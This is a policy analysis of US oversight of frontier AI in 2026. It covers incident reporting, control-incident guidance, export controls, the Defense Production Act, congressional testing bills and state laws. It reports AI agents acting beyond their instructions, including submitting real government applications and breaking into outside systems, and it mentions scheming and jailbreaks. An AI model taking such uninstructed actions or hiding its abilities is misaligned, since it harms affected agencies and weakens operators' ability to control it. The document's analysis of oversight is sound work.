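In August, former officials warned that autonomous agents could accidentally break into government systems through old equipment, contractors or agencies' own use of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*). In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its models might have targeted government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*).

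The Anthropic incident that followed drew a much stronger response, although it did little damage. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form submitted the real one on the State Department's website. It filed one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had compromised its systems.

Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. It told the State Department on October 8 and the Super Intelligence Force the next day, and published a report that evening. In the report, Anthropic confirmed the false tip to the Philadelphia police but gave no details about the other government agencies involved, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

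Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the police criticized a delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. The first visa application went unnoticed for about four months, and the company then took perhaps two weeks to report it. A rule requiring reports soon after discovery would have shortened only those two weeks. It would have helped more in the Australian case, where OpenAI knew about the breach for a month before it wrote to a general government inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its early findings sooner.

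### A mandate without a law behind it

On October 9, the task force told all AI companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, adding that the process was "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

But the statement cited no statute and set no penalty. It called reporting a "critical national security obligation" and referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, presumably the accord. The accord can't support a demand on the whole industry, because only six companies signed it and it isn't legally binding. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no statutory authority of its own. So the White House seems to have made a forceful request and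 called it a mandate. Large developers may comply anyway, for the same reasons that OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6, but a small foreign company has much less reason to.

The statement also did not define an incident, specify how soon "immediately" meant, or name an office to receive reports. Emil Michael's planned early-warning system might settle these points.

The administration may since have softened its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, says that in mid-November the task force advised agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that report serious incidents. The account relies on an unnamed official, so it is weak evidence. The policy would make some sense because, as Hoefer points out, an honest report shows what a company knew and when, which helps anyone who wants to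 sue or prosecute it. A promise from federal regulators would reduce the legal risk of reporting but would not stop private lawsuits.

### Three agencies that receive reports

On October 16, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The document also defines near-misses as events that create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but don't become one.

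By this definition, the visa applications look like a control incident, although no one hacked anything. An attacker tricking an agent with hidden instructions doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident, because the attacker told the agent what to do. The distinction is useful because control incidents call for better control of the model, while such attacks call for better protection against attackers. Michael's system is supposed to cover both.

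The agencies advise companies to limit agents' access to networks, prepare ways to shut the agents down quickly, and keep evidence after an incident. They also warn against relying only on other AI systems to watch the agents. According to Johnson, METR's president had told Congress that this was common because there were too many records for people to read.

Notifying the government is one of the ten practices in the guidance, and Hoefer reports that companies can share information with NIST, the NSA and CISA. But the agencies' published definitions and practices don't require any of them to investigate. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI let METR investigate. Critics object that developers rely too heavily on small nonprofits such as METR instead of established cybersecurity firms. A specialist in AI behavior may be better at working out why a model did something, and a security firm at finding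 out which systems it entered. GovAI found that such voluntary investigations produced useful lessons but were too limited in scope to answer some important questions.

NIST has also been studying who should do what after an incident. More than 400 people attended its May workshop on the subject. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's November announcement of the workshop report, still listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

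### Models that never leave the company

A model can cause harm even if no customer uses it. Hale (2026) writes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the October guidance is aimed especially at models that developers have not yet deployed and models with reduced safeguards. These models can be more dangerous than the public versions, but a developer can use one internally for months without telling any federal agency that it exists.

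Using a model internally doesn't start the 30-day period under EO 14409. CAISI can test an internally used model only if the developer offers it, and the accord's auditors report to the company's board. Stricter reviews before release could widen this gap in oversight, since a developer could avoid them by using its best model only internally.

### The December cryptography findings

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before telling the public. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

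Two agencies had already made statements about encryption that week. On December 2, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to move faster to newer encryption standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic had published separate research on this newer kind of encryption on November 30, and NIST responded on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards. The statements are compatible, because NIST was expressing confidence in the same standards the NSA wanted networks to adopt, but someone who read only the headlines could easily have thought the agencies disagreed.

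The government was better prepared for these findings than for the agent breaches. The NSA was already responsible for protecting national security systems, and NIST for writing the encryption standards that civilian agencies use. But neither can make an ordinary bank or hospital replace its encryption. The Treasury's clearinghouse may not help much either, because it mainly works with the makers of flawed programs, and a weak algorithm can be in thousands of products.

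No public rule required the two companies to come forward. EO 14409 lets a developer submit a model for testing but doesn't require it to report what the model discovers. A less careful company could have published the methods, or kept quiet while others remained exposed. The NSA also had a reason to want secrecy, since a weakness in common encryption could help it read foreign messages, but in this case it pushed the networks it protects to move quickly.

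### Makers that sign nothing

The August framework leaves out open-weight models, and CAISI can test them without their makers' permission only after the weights are public. Leaving out American developers' open-weight models was a choice, and the White House could invite those developers to share their models before publishing the weights.

A foreign developer with no American business, such as a Chinese company, has little reason to report an incident to the US government, and a new US reporting law would be difficult to enforce against it. The government can still test the developer's model and warn defenders, but no public document makes an agency responsible for issuing that warning within a set time. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations has urged the task force to make security for open-weight models one of its priorities, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House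 AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

### After release

When criminals use a released model in an attack, agencies can respond much as they would to any other hacking. In early December, for example, CISA issued advice on containing attacks by AI agents faster (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). The advice helps victims but doesn't change the model.

No agency has a public duty to retest a model after release, even if users find a way around its safeguards or a developer's update makes it more capable. CAISI's agreements allow such tests but don't require them, and CAISI can't order developers to fix their models.

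### What existing rules already cover

There is a reasonable argument that the government doesn't need a separate system for AI incidents, because a network is just as damaged whether a person or a model broke into it. Several reporting rules apply in either case:

- Civilian federal agencies must notify CISA of security incidents on their systems, including systems that contractors run, according to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*.
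- Defense contractors must report cyber incidents to a Defense Department center, as DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview* explains.
- A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report significant incidents and ransom payments to CISA, but PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* notes that the details depend on rules that CISA has to develop.

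These rules cover much of the damage that agents could do to important systems. Their main weakness is that they make the victim responsible for reporting. The State Department could hardly report the false visa applications as the work of an AI model until Anthropic told it. A victim also can't see the developer's records, which may be the only way to learn why the agent acted as it did. An ordinary software company may not fall under any of the three rules.

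Criminal law works well when a person deliberately uses a model to break into a computer, but poorly when an agent breaks in unasked, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access. Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility for such unasked breaches. They add that exposing personal data often triggers a duty to notify people, but most of the reported attacks did not expose any.

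### Missing, secret or unfunded

Secret documents may fill some of the apparent gaps. The August framework could cover models that act against instructions, and the classified annex to NSPM-11 might give the Energy Department a firmer role in testing AI models for nuclear risks. Congressional committees with the right clearances could check both documents.

Other duties are assigned, but the agencies lack the people or money to carry them out. CISA and CAISI were stretched even before they took on incident reports. If developers reported every escape and near-miss, the two agencies could struggle to read them all.

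Some gaps would remain even with more money or openness. No known federal rule clearly requires a developer to report that its agent has escaped, and no agency has to find out why. Nothing public requires a developer to tell the government about a dangerous model that it uses only internally.

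## Existing legal powers and the bills in Congress

Before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify withdrawing them. Officials could respond with an order because they had a statute to cite.

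EO 14409 did not change agencies' existing legal powers. Several older laws might apply to the release of a model, although Congress wrote none of them with AI models in mind. Members of Congress have also introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) reported in September in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. A few would require testing, and two proposals would let an agency block a model it considers too dangerous.

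### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. It lets the president make companies fill government orders ahead of others, and lets officials demand information from industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the power to demand information to make companies tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and share the results of their safety tests. The reporting was about to begin in late January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump revoked the order a year later.

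The duty gave officials test results but no say in what the developer did next. Officials can't use the Act to take over a model either. The original version let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The Act came up again in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military use of its technology. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers the dispute, in which the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on a model. An order to serve the military first might delay other customers' access, but it would be poorly suited to keeping a dangerous product off the market.

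Presidents have used the Act for purposes far from war, such as speeding up deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that the Act has become a general-purpose tool for presidents of both parties. That history would help a government lawyer defend another reporting duty for AI.

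But most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed from October to November 2025, and Congress then extended it only to September 30, 2026. Four provisions are permanent, but the power to demand information isn't one of them. A House bill would extend the Act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Without a renewal, a president who wanted to repeat Biden's order would need to base it on another law.

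### Export controls

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the June order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to notify a single company that it needs a license. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment, and the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

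This power appeals to officials because it works quickly. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and within hours nobody could use either model. Commerce lifted the last of the controls 18 days later, on June 30, according to the senators' letter in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). A customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued on June 23, but a court can rarely settle a new legal question in a week. Officials can therefore delay a model briefly even if their legal argument is poor.

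The argument, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines in detail, is open to serious doubt. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the rules apply only if someone "releases" the technology. A person who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In 2016, the department's own export bureau explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

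Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the export rules treat ordinary software more leniently. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

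Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an answer containing information needed to build a controlled cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. This could justify a ban on such answers, but for a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop them. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

The rule Commerce cited also fit the order poorly. It concerns military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models had.

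Export controls fit model weights better, because the weights are the technology itself. The Biden administration had put some weights on the control list, but President Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025. Even a valid control on weights wouldn't affect ordinary users of a hosted model, who never receive the weights. It would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, possibly including the engineers trying to fix the problem.

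In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. If enacted, it would remove much of the doubt about whether the controls cover such use in the future. Until then, the bill weakens any argument that Commerce already has this power, because it suggests that the House didn't think existing law covered remote use.

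More fundamentally, export law restricts only foreigners' access. The June order cut off Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from its foreign users. A developer that checked every user's nationality could have kept serving American customers, and might have launched a new model in the United States without a license. The rules also exempt some widely available software, so a developer that published its model's weights for anyone to download might be entirely exempt.

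The administration can still use the power as a threat. Officials told WIRED that they would let the models return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around its safeguards, a standard that security experts said might be impossible to meet. They accepted less than that guarantee after Anthropic blocked the jailbreak in question. Lau and colleagues report Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's warning that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company breaks its commitments. In August, the senators asked which laws the administration relies on when it asks a developer to change a model while mentioning export controls as the alternative.

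### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block many dealings that involve foreigners. The Treasury already uses it to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so remote access is easier to restrict under this act than under export law.

The Harvard Law Review nonetheless considers this an even weaker basis for restricting a model. Congress amended the Act to protect trade in "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The emergency that President Trump declared in 2019 over communications technology was mainly about foreign products entering the United States. A president could get around that limit by declaring a new emergency over AI, but the protection for information would remain. The government is not known to have used the Act to restrict access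 to an American frontier model.

### Nuclear secrets and secret patents

The Atomic Energy Act comes closer than any other existing law to letting officials stop a model's release because of the information it contains. The government can ask a court to stop someone from revealing nuclear weapons secrets, as it did against *The Progressive* in 1979. If a model's weights contained a workable bomb design, officials might seek a similar order against publishing them. They have not publicly tried this with an AI model. They would have to convince a judge that the model produces real secrets, and the company would probably argue that the order violates free speech. The 1979 case doesn't settle the free speech question because the government dropped it before an appeals court ruled. The Act also doesn't cover information that could help someone hack computers or spread disease.

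The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions on any subject, but only if someone seeks a patent. If publication would harm national security, the government can order the inventor to keep the invention secret for a year at a time. In 1978, officials imposed such an order on George Davida, a computer scientist who had applied to patent an encryption device, and withdrew it after protests. They could impose a similar order on a new method of attacking encryption, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026. But a developer can avoid the law by not applying for a patent, and most of what makes a frontier model valuable is easy to keep as a trade secret.

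### The government as a customer

Under existing law, agencies can refuse to buy a model unless its developer lets the government test it. This condition binds only companies that want federal business, so a developer could give up the contract and release the same model to everyone else.

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the administration went further than ending a contract and designated the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress intended for suppliers whose products an enemy could use to spy on or sabotage military systems. Rozenshtein calls the attempt legally dubious, and Anthropic was still challenging it in court in mid-June. When the export order came that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it showed that the Pentagon had been right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building".

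The dispute shows the risk of relying on government purchasing to make models safer. The Pentagon was punishing a developer for keeping restrictions on its model, and NSPM-11 later required national security agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government use. This gives developers that depend on those contracts a reason to remove safeguards. Officials also can't easily give up the best models, as the NSA's continued use of Mythos shows.

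### Where the federal bills stand

No bill requiring tests before release had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

| Proposal | Main effect | Furthest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department | Referred to the Commerce Committee in September 2025 |
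| Secure AI Development Act (Senate) | Compulsory access for the NSA | Sponsor released the text in July 2026 |
| Warner's mandatory-review bill (Senate) | Compulsory government review | One objection blocked it on September 29, 2026 |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's proposal (Senate) | Power to block models; override of state laws | Talks stalled in late September 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Legal basis for CAISI | Science Committee approved it on June 25, 2026 |
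| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (House) | Audits; override of state laws | Discussion draft in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Licensed outside assessors | Text dated July 22, 2026; supporters sought a committee vote in September |
| "Kill switch" bill (House) | Shutdown orders by Homeland Security | Introduced after the Hugging Face breach |
| Remote Access Security Act (House) | Export controls on remote use | Passed the House in January 2026 |

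### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the most direct proposal for compulsory testing on September 29, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) applies to any AI system that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. This stops a secretary from expanding the program alone, but the threshold could soon be out of date. Developers keep getting the same ability from less computing, and a specialized biology model could be dangerous even well below the threshold.

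The bill covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use, including by taking steps to start a training run. A company could therefore have duties long before it had a product. The bill would probably also apply to models that developers use only internally, which EO 14409 does not cover.

The bill would require covered developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program and to hand over, on request, whatever the program needs, which could include the model's code, weights and training data. Unlike EO 14409, the bill contains no specific protection for trade secrets, although the weights would be among a developer's most valuable assets.

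The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program. It would run standardized, classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The term covers much more than hacking:

- loss of control over the system
- "scheming", such as hiding its abilities from its operators
- the risk that a foreign enemy or terrorist group turns it into a weapon
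- threats to critical infrastructure
- significant harm to civil liberties, competition or the labor market

The national laboratories know a lot about weapons and computing but much less about labor markets. The definition of losing control is also very broad. It includes any behavior "contrary to its instruction or programming", so a model that ignored a request for a short answer might qualify, and the department would have to decide which failures matter.

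The program's red teams would have to be about as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and outside experts would make their own assessments where feasible. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks, and EO 14409 doesn't guarantee such a report.

Section 4 would bar anyone from deploying a covered system before meeting the duties to take part and provide information. Deployment means giving access to anyone outside the developer, so the ban would cover sharing a system with trusted partners and releasing its weights openly, as well as launching it to the public.

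The ban depends on whether the developer cooperates, not on how the model performs, so a company could hand over everything, receive an alarming report and launch the next day. The bill sets no time limit for testing and doesn't say whether a developer has to wait for its report. An Energy Secretary who wanted to hold back a model might argue that a developer hasn't finished taking part until the tests are over. The bill gives developers no special procedure for challenging that view.

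Developers would be fined at least $1 million a day for violations, with no upper limit. Violations would include releasing a model without taking part and refusing a request for information about an unreleased model.

The bill postpones a decision on permanent regulation. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a system of federal oversight to Congress, including standards and licensing requirements, and then update the plan at least once a year. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence", AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control. The bill lists nationalization as one option. It provides no money for this work, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

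Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in mid-September 2026 to hold a vote on their AI bill.

### Warner's bills and a single objection

On September 29, 2026, the day six companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would make government review of frontier models mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects, and a Republican objected. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

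The defeat shows little about how the Senate would vote, because a single senator's objection can block a request under this procedure. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had joined Warner's request. In an interview for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026), he argued that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens.

Warner had proposed a detailed plan for compulsory testing two months earlier. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require a developer to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. EO 14409 sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. The developer would also have to provide the weights and any software needed to run the model, so the NSA could test its own copy.

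Warner defines a frontier model by its abilities instead of computing power. The definition covers models that perform very well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This could include a small biology model that the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold would miss. A new AI Risk Board inside NIST would determine which abilities count. NIST, Commerce, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose members, and the Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some with ties to developers. The board would decide by majority vote, and its members would get security clearances.

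This would be a clear change from EO 14409, under which the NSA's director makes the "determination" after consulting others. It might take longer, though, because the board would have up to 120 days to hold its first meeting. Developers could also have trouble knowing which models the law covered until the board finished its tests.

A developer that didn't give the NSA access would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. After that, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal minimum. NIST, which has never punished AI companies, would help enforce the law by referring violations to the attorney general. Developers would also have to list their models in a public registry run by NIST.

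Under the bill, the NSA still couldn't stop a launch because of what it found. It could only issue "voluntary security guidance", which a developer could ignore. The bill would do more for defenders than the federal scheme does, because power companies, hospitals and other operators of critical infrastructure could test a model's effect on their own systems before its release. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) also describes a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, which wouldn't have forced anyone to disclose the agent breaches of that summer.

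### A legal basis for CAISI

Congress wrote the NSA's AI Security Center into law in the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2025, which passed as part of that year's defense bill. CAISI lacks this kind of legal protection. Congress passes a defense authorization act almost every year and often adds measures that might not get a vote on their own, such as the last extension of the Defense Production Act. Being added to one of these bills could be CAISI's best chance of a permanent legal basis.

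On June 25, the House Science Committee approved Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give CAISI that basis, and nine other AI bills. One of the nine would have NIST set up a voluntary program for reporting flaws in AI systems.

Obernolte, a California Republican, had already included CAISI in a larger draft that he released in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to a summary from Trahan's office. A law like this would stop a later administration from abolishing CAISI on its own, but would not necessarily protect a director from being forced out within days, as Collin Burns was. It also wouldn't guarantee a bigger budget, since Congress normally sets agency budgets each year.

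### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

The June draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, relies mainly on private auditors. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model, undergo two outside audits a year, and report critical safety incidents to CAISI. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

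CAISI would license the auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. This would give the center some power over them, since it could refuse a license to an auditor that was too close to the industry. It would also add a lot of work for an office that has struggled to keep a director. If auditors found a hazard, the developer would have to report it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The public summaries do not describe any power to stop a model because of a bad audit result.

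An industry critic quoted by the Washington Examiner complained of the draft's "aggressive auditing regime", while a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

In July, Obernolte followed it with *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026), under which licensed assessors would examine how "very large" developers run their companies and monitor risks. The accord also promises outside auditors, but the public would have more reason to trust assessors licensed by the government. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models during testing. In late August, Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) that he was also pushing for a committee to take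 up the bill in September.

### Proposals that could stop a model

The Senate negotiations involving Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune went further than the June draft. Thune's involvement mattered because, as majority leader, he largely controls which bills reach the floor. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

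Negotiators on the Senate AI bill wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care would generally require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The power to block models would give officials the formal veto they lack under EO 14409. In exchange, the bill would override state AI laws.

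Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by September 29, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce legislation before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Combining a federal veto with an override of state laws gives each side something it wants and a reason to reject the whole package.

In the House, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and members of both parties proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems after release if it considers them capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Such an order would work for a hosted model like Fable, but not for open weights that people have already downloaded. The department would need technical advice from CISA, which is short of staff.

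According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, the Trump administration has argued against heavy restrictions because they could make the United States less competitive. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, disagrees, saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". The administration somewhat undermined its argument in June, when its order shut down two leading American models without the standards or procedures that a statute could provide.

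### What California and New York require

While Congress debates, the states have passed the binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part.

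The law also covers some risks from models that stay inside the company. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. No known federal rule requires this. But the developers make these assessments themselves, and a summary may reveal much less than a test by an independent expert. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

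New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely follows California's law. Like that law, it requires developers to publish safety plans. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither state tests models before release or requires developers to get permission to launch. The laws can still affect a release, because a developer that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it risks a penalty. The federal accord has no equivalent penalty. The state laws also protect people elsewhere, since large developers usually sell the same model throughout the country and anyone can read the published reports.

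### The dispute over state laws

Developers and many Republicans want one national standard instead of a different law in each state, but Congress has struggled to agree on one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order didn't cancel any of those laws, which only Congress or the courts can do.

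The June draft's override is narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would last three years and apply only to state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, including those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws such as those on privacy and consumer protection.

A coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies objected to trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups asked for mandatory government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and evaluations before a company uses a model internally. They also asked Congress to let states add stricter rules.

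The objection is strongest against an override of state rules that comes with only voluntary federal rules. It is weaker against the June draft, whose twice-yearly audits go beyond what California requires. But if the draft's override took effect before CAISI had licensed any auditors, developers would be free of the state rules with no federal audits in place.

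## Voluntary classified testing compared with testing required by law

Under both EO 14409 and the main Senate bills, government testers would examine frontier models before public release. Developers can refuse testing under the order, but the bills would fine them for refusing. Testing required by law could also be classified. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would classify its tests, and Warner's bill would assign the work to the NSA.

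The table compares the current scheme with one possible law, which would require testing before release, let developers appeal and let an agency delay a dangerous model. Most of the bills in Congress would do less.

| Point | Voluntary classified scheme | Testing required by law | Stronger form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access when a company is unwilling | Officials can ask or apply pressure | Fines for refusing | Law |
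| Range of risks | Hacking, by the order's text | Whatever Congress lists | Law, slightly |
| Speed of change | Officials can revise tests at any time | Some changes may need a new act | Voluntary scheme |
| Protection of secrets | Terms that each developer accepts | Similar precautions, with penalties for leaks | Neither |
| Independence of findings | Officials decide what to publish | Congress can require reports | Law |
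| Survival under a new president | A signature can end it | Congress has to repeal it | Law |
| What follows a bad result | Officials improvise | Fixed steps and an appeal | Law, if it includes a power to delay |

### How the differences arise

A fine makes developers give testers access only if it is large enough. Warner's minimum fine of $100,000 a day comes to $36.5 million a year, which a developer earning billions might decide to pay rather than give testers access. The EU ties its maximum fine to a company's worldwide sales, so larger companies can face larger fines.

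Meta's case illustrates what legal powers add to voluntary agreements. Meta isn't among the five developers with known CAISI agreements, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes it as the best-known company that hadn't signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models by May 2026. CAISI can only ask Meta for an unreleased model. The European Commission can demand information whether or not Meta has signed, and it can fine a company just for refusing, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes.

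The narrow range of EO 14409 is a political choice. President Trump could add biological weapons to the benchmark with another order, and CAISI's voluntary agreements already cover them. A law would prevent officials from dropping a danger from the list just because it had become inconvenient.

The voluntary scheme is better at keeping up with the technology. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the NSA's continually maintained benchmark with the public criteria in the EU's AI Act. The NSA can add a new kind of attack to its tests without telling anyone. Congress could make required testing almost as adaptable by setting the duties in law and leaving the tests to experts, as Warner's bill does. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is more rigid because Congress would have to approve any new definition of the systems it covers.

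Neither voluntary nor mandatory testing is clearly better at protecting developers' secrets, because a copy of a model needs much the same security in either case. Developers have some bargaining power when testing is voluntary, since they can withdraw if the terms are poor. They would lose that option if Congress required testing, but Congress could also make leaking their secrets a crime, which a president can't do by order. Foreign developers may be reluctant to share their models under either system. Ropes & Gray warns that giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise security concerns in a developer's home country.

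Officials and developers can both put pressure on a tester's findings. Officials stopped CAISI from publishing its reviews just by instructing it not to, and they couldn't lawfully have done so if an act of Congress had required the reviews. A tester that relies on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model also has a reason to soften its findings. There is no public evidence that CAISI or UK AISI has done this, but a legal right to access the next model would remove that reason.

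A law is harder to end than an executive order, but it doesn't guarantee the work gets done. CISA lost about a third of its staff while the law behind it stayed in force. The Defense Production Act lapsed for part of 2025 because Congress didn't renew it in time. EO 14409 is even weaker because agencies carry it out only "subject to the availability of appropriations".

Voluntary and legally required testing differ most after a bad result, although requiring tests alone wouldn't change much. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal and Warner bills, a developer could still launch a model after reading an alarming test report. A law improves on the current scheme only if it also specifies who can delay a model, for how long and on what evidence. Without such rules, officials have to rely on a phone call or on a statute written for another purpose, as they did with Anthropic in June 2026.

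### Britain's well-funded volunteers

UK AISI has had the money and staff that CAISI lacks. It says it receives £66 million a year, employs more than 100 technical staff and has priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* reported that UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by the time of its first trends report.

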